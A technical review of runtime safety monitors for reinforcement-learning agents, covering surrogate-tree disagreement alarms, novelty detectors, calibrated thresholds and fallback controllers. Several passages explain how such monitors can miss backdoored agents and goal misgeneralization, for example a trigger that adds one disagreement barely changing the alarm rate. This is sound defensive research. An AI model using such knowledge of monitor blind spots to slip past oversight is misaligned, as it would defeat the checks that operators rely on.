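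Most of those statistics may be unnecessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the isolation forests but used only two numbers for each window of ten observations. One is the average. The other measures how similar the latest value, x₁₀, is to the nine before it:

$$k = s \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10} - x_i)^2\right)$$

The constants s and σ set the scale. The average responds to a lasting shift, and k responds to a change in the short-term pattern. Training took about two seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. The table averages the AUROC scores that Aljaafari and colleagues report. The last two rows are for a simulated robot arm with changes such as a heavier body or an outside force.

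| Type of change | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise becomes correlated over time (24 tests) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Minor change to the arm or its actions (5 tests) | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Severe change to the arm or its actions (5 tests) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Prediction error is best for detecting severe changes, which show up within a step or two, and window statistics are best for gradual ones. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both.

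A surrogate tree would probably miss the altered noise. Each noisy observation looks normal on its own, and a tree that takes one observation at a time cannot detect a pattern across ten of them. Changes in physics are similarly hard to detect. If gravity increases, the agent and the tree still receive the same kinds of positions and speeds at first, and they keep agreeing on actions that no longer have the same effect.

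Prediction error can reveal such changes. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, used agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to their actions. Engineers usually discard the world model after training. The researchers kept it running and had it predict the next 16 observations at every step. With x̂ for a predicted observation and x for the real one, the error is

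$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|$$

When gravity increased by 50%, a simulated walking figure fell repeatedly, and the error rose with each fall. The error also peaked when a real 600-gram quadcopter was hit with a broomstick. In a simulated robot arm, the error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0 after the elbow's gear ratio tripled. But it had reached about 1.5 earlier in the same run, when the arm was working normally and picking up a ball. A high error can therefore mean the task is in a difficult phase, much as disagreement with a tree can mean the state is hard to imitate.

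The full error is also available only after 16 more steps, whereas an engineer can compare a tree with the agent before the agent's action takes effect. This is an advantage when one action can cause an accident.

### No direct test so far

A literature search in late 2026 found no study that uses disagreement between an agent and a distilled tree as a runtime alarm. Researchers who distil trees usually want to replace the agent. Al-Tamari and Kadour compared their pole-balancing tree with its agent on recorded states, then put the tree in control, and it succeeded in all 50 test episodes. Dmitruka and Freivalds also tested their power-grid tree as a controller, not as a monitor. Al-Tamari and Kadour's agent varies its force smoothly, while each leaf of their tree applies one fixed force, so the two differ slightly almost all the time. An alarm would have to ignore those differences.

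Researchers who study runtime alarms tend to use other signals. *RESCUE* (2026) compares four kinds of monitor for robot policies, none of which uses a surrogate: the time since the robot last made progress, the jerkiness of its movements, the disagreement among several actions sampled from the same policy, and a classifier applied to the policy's internal activity.

A direct test would not be difficult. Engineers could change the environment partway through an episode, as Nasvytis and colleagues did, and record whether the tree and the agent disagree before and after the change. If they disagree in a fraction q of familiar states and a fraction p of novel ones, the AUROC of a single comparison is

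$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

For the drones, q is 2.1%. If the tree's actions in novel states were unrelated to the agent's, the two would disagree in about 80% of those states (p), and the AUROC would be 0.89. The tree would have to disagree with the agent in about 66% of novel states to match DEEDEE's average AUROC of 0.82 in the noise tests. Counting disagreements over several steps could lower that requirement, unless the tree and the agent happen to agree at every step.

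## Sorting risky disagreements from harmless ones

In the drone study, the trees disagreed with their networks about 21 times per mission, and hardly any of these disagreements could have led to a collision. Engineers cannot investigate every disagreement by hand, and they cannot identify the risky ones by novelty alone, because many novel states are harmless. They need to know what each of the two actions would lead to, which they can often find out if they have a simulator.

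### Examining a disagreement state

Suppose a monitor has saved a state in which the agent chose one action and its surrogate another. Engineers can examine it in four steps:

1. Estimate the value gap from the agent's Q-values, as Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π̂(s)). This takes almost no time, so it helps to decide which states to examine first.
2. Load the state into a simulator and run it forward many times from each action, with the agent in control after that action. The difference in average return is a second estimate of the value gap, and it does not rely on the agent's Q-values.
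3. Run the surrogate's action again, this time leaving the surrogate in control.
4. In every run, record whether anything crossed a safety limit, such as two drones entering the same cell. Compare these counts separately from the reward.

The third step matters because the agent may undo the surrogate's choice. An agent heading for the wrong place will turn back towards it after the surrogate makes one move. Both sets of runs in the second step then end equally badly, so the value gap looks negligible.

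One run per action is rarely enough, because luck can swamp the effect of the action. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, give an example from language models that call software tools. In one group of runs, the model needed a tool that was not yet available and declined to act every time, yet its reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened in later turns. To separate the two effects, the researchers hold each action fixed and resample everything that follows it. For an outcome z that starts from state s, the variance splits into two parts:

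$$\mathrm{Var}(z \mid s) = \mathrm{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid s, a]\big) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid s, a)\big]$$

The first part measures how much the choice of action matters, and the second measures later luck. The researchers used the first part to decide which turn of a conversation to train. On tasks with a missing tool, training the turn with the higher score raised accuracy from 14% to 28%, while training the other turn lowered it to 9.5%.

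*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives rules for how many runs to make and how long they should last. Runs are added until the margin of error is small enough. At 95% confidence, that margin is about 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the results and N is the number of runs. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, stopping after h steps misses a share γʰ of the discounted total, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, missing no more than 1% takes 459 steps. A drone mission lasts only 200 steps, so those runs should continue to the end. The safety check needs full-length runs anyway, since discounting makes a late crash count for less than an early one.

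The method requires a simulator that can save and reload a state, or one that responds identically whenever engineers replay the same actions from the start. The method is usually too slow to use while the agent is operating.

| Result of the runs | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent's action earns more, and neither action crosses a safety limit | The tree is too small, or lacks a feature or enough examples |
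| The surrogate's action earns more, and neither crosses a limit | The agent made a mistake, or departed from its usual behaviour for some reason that the reward does not capture |
| The two earn the same, and neither crosses a limit | Near-indifference, unless the reward omits something important |
| Only the agent's action leads to a crossed limit | Risky behaviour, whatever the reward |
| Only the surrogate's action leads to a crossed limit | A fault in the tree, which matters if the tree might take control or if a safety proof depends on it |
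| Both actions lead to a crossed limit | An earlier decision probably caused the danger |

The surrogate can outperform the agent when the agent departs from its usual rule, either because of random sampling, as in the power-grid study, or because of a hidden trigger.

### A worked example

A drone's last target is three cells to its right, and another drone is flying nearby. The network moves the drone right, while the tree moves it up, starting a detour that takes five moves in total. Any collision on the direct route happens on the second move. The rewards come from Farooq and Iqbal, with γ = 0.99 and only this target counted. The simulation results are invented.

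| | Right (agent) | Up (surrogate) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to reach the target | 3 | 5 |
| Agent's own Q-value | 9.77 | 9.56 |
| Average return over 1,000 runs | 9.71 | 9.55 |
| Runs with a collision | 60 | 5 |

The agent's choice earns slightly more reward than the tree's, but its route leads to twelve times as many collisions. Its 6% risk from a single decision is also far above the 1% that Farooq and Iqbal allow for a whole mission. An engineer who sorted disagreements by value gap would probably never look at this one, because the gap in the simulation is only 0.16 out of a return of nearly 10.

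The problem doesn't show up in the reward because a collision subtracts one point and the detour subtracts about 0.2, so the direct route would earn more until its collision rate reached about 22%. The Q-values match what the two routes would earn if collisions never happened, so the network seems not to have learned about this danger at all.

With 50 runs per action instead of 1,000, the engineers would expect about three collisions for one action and none for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need more runs to compare the actions on rarer accidents.

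### When the agent's values are wrong

The agent's Q-values are least trustworthy where the agent has learned the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

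The agent's value estimates had the same flaw. They were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. If a surrogate had turned back for the coin, its choice would have had a lower estimated value than running to the end, so the first step of the examination would have misclassified the disagreement. The second step could easily have missed the error too, because the agent would have taken over after one move and run for the end again. The third step could have exposed it, because a surrogate left in control could reach the coin and collect the reward.

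The estimates did not even describe the agent's behaviour reliably. They peaked just before the end wall, where the coin used to be, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that a standard training method still produces wrong goals of this kind in grid worlds, but that methods that train on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score are more robust.

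In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent's estimates were wrong, so comparing the rewards each policy earns in simulation can reveal the problem. In the drone example, the reward gives too little weight to safety, so only a separate count of collisions reveals the risk.

### Critical states

Engineers can save effort by starting with critical states, where the choice of action strongly affects the outcome. A cheap test is the difference between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values, which is essentially the weight that VIPER uses. Grushin and colleagues compared this kind of test with a direct measurement. They replace the agent's actions with random ones for n steps from time t, then return control to the agent and measure the lost reward:

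$$c(t, n) = \mathbb{E}[\text{return with the agent's actions}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{return with } n \text{ random actions}]$$

*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on the same approach, explains that a policy's own outputs may not reflect its failings, which is a reason to use random actions instead.

The low-compute test was noisy. One Pong agent won nearly every point, yet its network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations. Grushin and colleagues therefore convert the test's result into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can probably take before losing more than a chosen amount. In Beamrider, a shooting game, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47% of one agent's losses.

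Critical states also seem to be a minority for language-model agents. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching the web. It resampled the agent's action in 294 states from 70 tasks, then let the agent continue with its most probable choices. In more than half of the states, the new actions had almost no effect on the final reward. In about a tenth, the standard deviation of the reward exceeded 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, that means the agent succeeded with between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions.

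This measure can miss dangerous states because it covers only actions that the agent is likely to take. An agent with a backdoor might choose the same harmful action every time the trigger appears. Resampling would then change nothing, and the state would count as uncritical. Shen and colleagues propose a substitute that needs less computation, which is to measure how evenly the agent spreads its probability over different actions, but this would miss the state too. Trying random actions or the surrogate's action would reveal that a better action was available.

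### Choosing disagreements to show to people

Simulation can narrow a long list of disagreements, but a person may still have to judge those that remain. Amitai and Amir developed a way to choose which disagreement states to show that person, although they compared two trained agents, not an agent and a surrogate. One agent plays while the program checks which action the other would take in each state. Whenever the two differ, the second agent takes over in a copy of the game for five or ten steps, and then the program returns to the original game. The agents then swap roles, because each leads the game into different states.

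To rank the disagreements, the program compares the states in which the two agents end up:

$$\text{importance} = \left|V(s_{\text{first}}) - V(s_{\text{second}})\right|$$

V is the sum of both agents' value estimates, with each agent's estimates rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the program judges by the end points, disagreements that soon stop mattering rank low. It then picks five clips that do not overlap too much.

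The method is harder to apply to a surrogate tree, because a tree trained only on actions has no value estimates. The ranking would have to rely on the agent's estimates alone, so it would repeat the agent's mistakes. It would be better to rank disagreements by the actual rewards and safety violations from the simulation.

Amitai and Amir tested their clips on people recruited online. In the first study, 74 participants were asked to pick the better of two agents that play Frogger, a game about guiding a frog across a road and a river. Some saw the disagreement clips, and the others saw clips from HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that selects each agent's most important moments separately. People who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs of agents. The HIGHLIGHTS clips included one of the best agent hopping back and forth between logs, which several people took for indecision.

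The second study was less conclusive. In it, 45 people judged which of two driving agents showed more of some trait, such as keeping its distance. They did significantly better with the disagreement clips for one pair of agents, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question about the other pair, they did worse with the disagreement clips, though not significantly. Participants had no clear preference between the methods. With only five clips per summary, a single unrepresentative clip can mislead people under either method.

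A later experiment is closer to a safety check. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent in a small grid world and then judge whether the resulting update had improved it. When an update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7% of judgements were correct among people who saw the old and new versions on the board where the two versions' scores differed most, compared with 42.0% among people who saw them on the board they had just corrected. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so asking people which display they liked would not have identified the better one. Solomon and colleagues chose the boards by the true score, which they had defined themselves, so engineers who rank disagreements by an agent's own estimates would probably get worse results.

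### Unfamiliar but harmless

The same sorting problem arises with novelty detectors. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 episodes. They then changed the task in five ways without retraining the arm. They counted a safety violation whenever the box fell to the floor, or fell onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. For each violation, they replayed the episode repeatedly, freezing the arm one step earlier each time, until freezing it prevented the fall.

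| Change (100 episodes each) | Task completed | Episodes with a violation | Preventable by freezing the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box moving at a constant speed | 44 | 68 | 27 |

Whether the arm succeeded did not determine whether the episode was safe. With the heavy box, the arm failed 18 times but had violations in 30 episodes, so at least 12 successful episodes included a dangerous fall. With the large box, it failed 86 times, and at least 34 of those failures were safe.

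Haider and colleagues tested three detectors. One measured the distance to the nearest training state, one predicted several steps ahead, and the third, PEDM, predicted the next state. At first they counted every step in a changed environment as unknown. By that definition all three did well, with average AUROC scores of about 0.90.

The next test was whether the alarm sounded early enough to prevent a violation. The detectors now caught only 52% to 65% of preventable violations, with false positive rates of 81% to 85%. An alarm about a box near the edge of the table was correct under the first definition, but under the second it was a false alarm in most episodes because the arm usually avoided a violation.

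The second test is somewhat harsh. It counted late alarms as misses, and the researchers had set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary steps would trigger an alarm, so false alarms add up over an episode. Even so, Haider and colleagues conclude that novelty detection is too sensitive to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones.

The best detector also depended on what had changed. The distance measure worked best for boxes near the edge. With the heavy box, which looks like any other until the arm tries to lift it, the distance measure caught 10% of the preventable violations, compared with 43% for PEDM.

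Even a surrogate that detected novelty perfectly would raise the same false alarms. When the agent and surrogate disagree, we can still compare their two actions in simulation, but the comparison works only if the simulator includes whatever has changed. If a box's weight has changed and the simulator still uses the old weight, both actions may look safe.

### Predicting violations directly

To prevent accidents, engineers can also train a model to predict them without using a surrogate. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2023) does this using only the agent's Q-values. It divides each Q-value by a constant, rounds up, and groups states whose rounded values all match. In a highway driving task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the probability of a safety violation from the groups the agent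 has visited so far in the episode. *SMARLA* raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that probability exceeds 50%.

| Task (1,000 test episodes each) | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 105 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Driving on a highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 |

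The first two results are excellent. SMARLA did worse on the highway, where other vehicles make the outcome harder to predict. It missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Some of the correct alarms came only one step before the crash.

SMARLA needs examples of failure to train on, and its training data for each task included between 215 and 279 unsafe episodes. The drone networks collided in about 0.2% of missions, so collecting 200 missions with collisions would take about 100,000 flights. That may be feasible in simulation but not with real drones. SMARLA also ignores any group of states that was absent from its training data, so when the agent reaches one, the prediction relies on the other groups.

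This method can work with inaccurate Q-values as long as they differ between safe and unsafe states, because the forest can learn that a certain pattern of wrong values tends to precede an accident. In CoinRun, the value estimates were about the same with and without a coin, so a monitor using only those estimates could not have learned to recognise a missed coin.

A direct predictor works better when engineers can define the harm precisely, have hundreds of examples of it, and expect the agent to operate in similar conditions. It can also catch dangers that both the agent and its surrogate miss, such as a collision that both would steer into. Disagreement is more useful for harms that nobody has recorded yet, and the surrogate also provides an alternative action and a readable reason for choosing it. Zolfagharian and colleagues found that a prediction takes only a few milliseconds, so engineers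 can run both methods together.

Similar predictors now exist for language-model agents. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that classifies each proposed action by its effect on safety, then looks up the probability of a violation within the next few steps. *ProbGuard* (2025) calculates such probabilities with PRISM, the model checker from the drone study. In its tests, an agent carrying out physical tasks without the monitor violated safety rules in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. With the monitor set to favor safety over progress, the agent completed only 10.4%.

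## Setting the alarm and acting on it

Engineers who use disagreement as an alarm have to decide how much of it should trigger the alarm and what should happen when it goes off. Both decisions depend on how often the agent and surrogate disagree in normal operation and how rare accidents are.

### Choosing a threshold

Comparing two actions shows only whether they are the same or different. To get a graded anomaly score, engineers can count the disagreements so far in the episode, count only those in the last ten steps, or add up the value gaps. They then set a threshold using normal episodes that the surrogate was not trained on.

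An alarm threshold set at the score that only 1% of normal steps exceed can still cause false alarms in many missions. If steps were independent, a 200-step mission would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Successive steps are similar, so the real figure is probably lower, but it cannot be calculated from the per-step rate alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore treats a whole run as the unit and limits the probability of any false alarm during a new successful run.

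Conformal calibration is a simple way to set such a limit. Engineers record N normal episodes, note the highest score in each, and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. If they accept false alarms in a share α of normal episodes, the threshold is the peak in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 episodes and α = 5%, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest peak of all. A new normal episode is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores. Stricter limits need more data: at least 99 episodes for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

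Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, calibrated their monitors on 19 successful runs per task, then tested them on 80 successful and 320 failed runs of tasks such as picking up a needle. Their best monitor predicts what a camera on the robot's wrist should record after the next few commands. It caught 95.6% of failures, with false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. An alarm based on disagreement among three trained policies caught only 32.2% at the same false-alarm rate, and none of the 20 runs in which the needle slipped. The researchers note that a monitor that uses only actions can miss unexpected physical effects. A surrogate tree has the same weakness, although it might perform differently from three similar policies.

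The limit on false alarms also holds only if new episodes come from the same source as the recorded ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that this assumption is less likely to hold for tasks absent from the calibration data. For the drones, a threshold set using random starting positions would not guarantee the same limit for launches from one corner.

Some phases of a task normally produce higher scores than others, so *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) uses a threshold that changes during a run. A changing threshold does not always improve detection. In the surgical tests, it reduced the best monitor's detection rate to 87.5%, though it also eliminated the false alarms.

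A well-calibrated threshold can still fail to detect rare behaviour. If the drone team's roughly 21 disagreements per mission were independent, about 95% of normal missions would have 29 or fewer, so the alarm would sound at the 30th. A backdoor that added one disagreement to a mission would raise the chance of an alarm by only about two percentage points.

### Limiting missed warnings instead

The same method can limit missed warnings if engineers calibrate it on failures. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) does this for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact handling is still unknown. In the paper's simulation, the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the warning has to come 0.25 seconds before that.

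The researchers simulated aircraft with randomly varied handling until they had 50 unsafe flights. Their monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its last three observations, then checks whether the prediction is closer to known unsafe cases or known safe ones. They set the threshold so that the monitor would miss at most a chosen share of unsafe flights. The pilot also sees a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers indicating greater danger. It is roughly the share of the 50 unsafe flights that looked at least as safe as the current one shortly before they failed.

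In tests on 500 simulated flights, the monitor's miss rate stayed within the chosen limit. Feldman and colleagues measured false alarms separately because the limit does not restrict them. An alarm that sounded constantly would have no misses and so would meet the limit. Collecting 50 drone missions with collisions would take about 25,000 simulated flights.

### Adding up evidence during an episode

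A run of high scores is a better reason to interrupt an agent than one noisy score. In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) smoothed the error from random network distillation over an episode. They compared it with the average error in 250 normal episodes to decide when to replace the agent with another controller. In one example, from a version of the game Breakout with a slightly lighter background, their method indicated a switch after about 50 steps. They had tuned the detector on the same kind of colour change, so the test provides little evidence about other changes.

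Anytime-valid tests give a firmer guarantee, because engineers can check the evidence after every step without increasing the false-alarm rate. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that everything is normal. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor E, which must average at most 1 if the claim is true:

$$M_t = E_1 \times E_2 \times \cdots \times E_t$$

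If the claim is true, the probability that the stake M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Setting the alarm to sound when M reaches 20 therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

Suppose a drone and its tree normally disagree in at most 2.1% of steps, and the test bets on a rise to 10%. Each disagreement multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.021, or 4.76, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.90/0.979, or 0.92. Two disagreements in the first two steps bring the stake to 22.7 and trigger the alarm. If ten agreements come between them, the stake reaches only 9.8. But the 2.1% limit has to hold at every step, regardless of earlier steps. The drone and tree disagree more often in crowded areas, so a normal flight through a crowd could break the guarantee unless engineers use a higher normal rate there.

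*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to a different safety argument. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns each state a nonnegative number that is at least 1 if the state is unsafe. If B never rises on average as the system runs, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B. For example, if B starts at 0.02, that probability is at most 2%. But when engineers learn B from data, it may rise on average in states they did not sample, or after the environment changes.

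The test therefore bets that B is rising. Its factor is E = 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before that change is known. When B has recently been falling, the bet is zero, so a long quiet period does not use up the stake. With valid certificates and a 5% limit on false alarms, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%.

Cao and colleagues also connected the alarm to an emergency stop on a robot arm in 180 runs with faults, such as rotated commands or a force pushing the hand. The stop reduced the number of runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 83 to 19. In some of those 19, the arm left after only 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. To get earlier alarms, they had lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which weakened the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With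 a constant threshold, the arm would have left the workspace in 40 runs.

The alarm detects that the certificate has stopped working, which doesn't always mean the system is in danger. In another system, it sounded in 47% of runs after a disturbance, and none of those runs became unsafe. The false-alarm guarantee covers only one episode at a time. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 100 episodes, engineers could allow 0.05% per episode, but the stake would then have to reach 2,000 instead of 20 before sounding the alarm.

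### Why most alarms are false

An alarm at every disagreement would sound about 21 times per full-length drone mission, but only about one mission in 500 includes a collision. Even if one alarm preceded each collision, precision (the share of alarms that precede a real accident) would be about 0.01%.

Engineers can raise precision by ignoring some disagreements. Farooq and Iqbal found that 7% of the disagreements they studied occurred within two cells of another drone, and the second row below counts only those as alarms. The last two rows assume, for illustration, that engineers also keep only the 5% of those alarms with the largest value gaps.

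| Alarms kept | Per mission | Per 10,000 missions | Collisions with a warning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 210,000 | 20 at most | 1 in 10,500 |
| Within two cells of another drone | 1.5 | 14,700 | 20 at most | 1 in 735 |
| The same, with the largest value gaps | 0.07 | 735 | 20 if the filter loses none | 1 in 37 |
| The same, with the largest value gaps | 0.07 | 735 | 10 if it loses half | 1 in 74 |

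Both filters can remove alarms that matter, because a wrong turn farther from other drones can still lead to a collision later, and a risky action can have a small value gap.

Better detectors face the same arithmetic. In the surgical tests, four fifths of the runs were failures, so nearly every alarm was correct. If only 0.2% of runs were failures, the same monitor, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, would be correct in

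$$\frac{0.002 \times 0.956}{0.002 \times 0.956 + 0.998 \times 0.025} \approx 7\%$$

of its alarms. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.19%, which takes more than 500 normal episodes to calibrate.

### What to do when the alarm sounds

Low precision matters less when responding to an alarm takes little effort. Logging a disagreement takes almost none and lets engineers examine the state later in simulation, but it does not prevent the accident. Asking a person can prevent it only if the agent can wait safely for an answer, and nobody will carefully answer 21 questions per mission.

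A faster response is to slow down or stop. A robot arm can lock its joints, and a drone on the grid can stay in its cell, although another drone may still fly into it. If every close-range alarm delayed the mission by one step, the delays would reduce the reward by about 7 points for each collision they could prevent, while a collision reduces it by only one point. The pauses are not worthwhile by that measure, but an operator who has to replace the drones would probably still want them.

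The strongest response is to hand control to a fallback controller, which must be safer than the agent in the state where it takes over.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers had a design for this kind of handover, the Simplex architecture, before neural networks became common in control. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller is simple enough to analyse and may do little more than bring the system to a halt. A safety monitor selects which of the two controllers runs the system.

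For an inverted pendulum, the researchers calculate a region of angles and speeds from which the safe controller can always bring the pole back to balance. The neural network can take any action while the pole is inside that region, but the monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the pole leaves it, because the safe controller may not be able to rebalance the pole from outside. For a wheeled rover, whose surroundings are harder to describe with equations, they use limits on speed and on distance from obstacles.

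The switch must also come early enough. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) calculate a region containing every state the system could reach in the near future and check a safety certificate throughout that region. If the look-ahead covers the time a vehicle needs to stop, the vehicle can start braking while the certificate still holds.

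*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback need not offer the same functions as the agent. A drone's fallback, for example, could move it away from its neighbours and then keep it still, without looking for targets.

### Can the surrogate be the fallback?

A surrogate can work as a fallback if engineers build it for that purpose. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that distils a network into a short program, with a heavy penalty whenever the program reaches an unsafe state. Software then searches for a proof that the program, once inside a set of states, never leaves it. If the proof fails for some starting states, the method fits another formula for those states. The finished program for a pendulum had three formulas.

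At every step, the system predicts where the network's action would lead. If the next state is inside the proved set, the network's action goes ahead; otherwise, the program acts. The network alone let the pendulum swing too far in 60 of 1,000 runs. With the program as a fallback, this never happened, and the program acted in only 65 of five million decisions. The program would have been a poor replacement for the network because, on its own, it took longer to settle the system in all 15 tasks. On cart-pole, it needed 1,913 steps, compared with 681 for the protected network.

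These results relied on known equations of motion and at most 18 variables. The trigger was also a predicted exit from the proved set, not a disagreement. The two controllers could keep choosing different actions without a handover, as long as the network's actions kept the system in the set.

If the surrogate's action replaces the agent's whenever the two differ, the system always takes the surrogate's action, because the two actions are the same in every other case. Using disagreement as the trigger for this override therefore makes the agent redundant. For the drones, it would mean replacing the networks with trees that do slightly worse on both collisions and captures.

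Handing over only at filtered alarms avoids this, but the surrogate then takes control in the states where it has failed to copy the agent. If it failed because it lacks a feature, such as a neighbour's message, it will still lack that feature when it takes over. Engineers should therefore start the surrogate from saved alarm states and count the accidents, since an average safety score from random starting positions is a poor guide to how it performs in those states.

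Repeated switching can cause problems that neither policy would cause alone. Suppose that in one cell the network moves right and the tree would move up, but the filter discards the disagreement. In the next cell, close to another drone, the alarm sounds and the tree moves back left. The drone shuttles between the two cells, although the network alone would have continued right and the tree alone would have gone up. Switching back and forth for longer can lead to states missing from both models' training data.

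Something similar happened with a simulated line of eight cars in the 2019 study. After each correction, the network immediately chose another unsafe action, and the program had to act 1,080 times, although the network alone had failed in only 40 runs. The program kept the cars safe because its proof covered every state in which it took over, a protection that an unproved tree lacks. One common remedy for this repeated switching is hysteresis, which means using a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. For example, the surrogate might keep control until the score has stayed well below the threshold for 20 steps.

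### Where the alarm fits among runtime monitors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three types. An operating-condition monitor checks whether the system is being used as its designers intended. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the model itself is going wrong. This last type includes any monitor that reads the model's outputs or internal activity.

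Disagreement with a surrogate belongs to the last type because it depends on the agent's action. Like other monitors of this type, it cannot distinguish a strange input from a mistake on an ordinary one. For drones launched from one corner, a check of their starting positions would give a clear warning before take-off.

The researchers tested one monitor of each type on a network that locates runways in images. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images.

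| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out of distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out of model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The out-of-model-scope monitor, which examined the network's internal activity, rejected far fewer correct results than the others and caught almost as many errors. But it did badly on corrupted images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this monitor caught errors on only 4.7%, while the out-of-distribution monitor caught them all. A disagreement alarm may have a similar weakness, so it makes sense to check for unfamiliar states first. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but Dario and colleagues consider the number of correct results rejected too high for safety-critical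 use.

### Judging a monitor

The three columns in that table are a good starting point for judging any monitor, and engineers should calculate them on episodes they did not use to set the threshold. If accidents are more common in the test set than in real operation, they also need to recalculate precision at the real accident rate.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can have a low average detection time by sounding immediately in every run, or by sounding in very few. It therefore reports detection time together with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. An alarm that always sounds scores 50%. An alarm must also leave enough time to respond. The surgical monitor sounded on average about a second after a failure began, which may be soon enough to limit the damage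 but is too late to prevent the failure.

The final test should include the response to the alarm, because an accurate alarm can still lead to a harmful handover. Engineers should count accidents and completed tasks with the monitor on and off. In the robot-arm study, the stop cut unsafe runs by more than three quarters, while completed tasks fell from 12 to 10 out of 180. The drop was small mainly because the faults had already ruined most of the tasks.

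An alarm that sounds at random, as often as the monitor does, is also a useful baseline. If each of five drones had a 2.1% chance of triggering an alarm at every step, at least one alarm would sound in the ten steps before about 65% of collisions. A disagreement alarm that preceded 65% of collisions would therefore be no better than chance.

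## Testing whether disagreement exposes misaligned or deceptive behaviour

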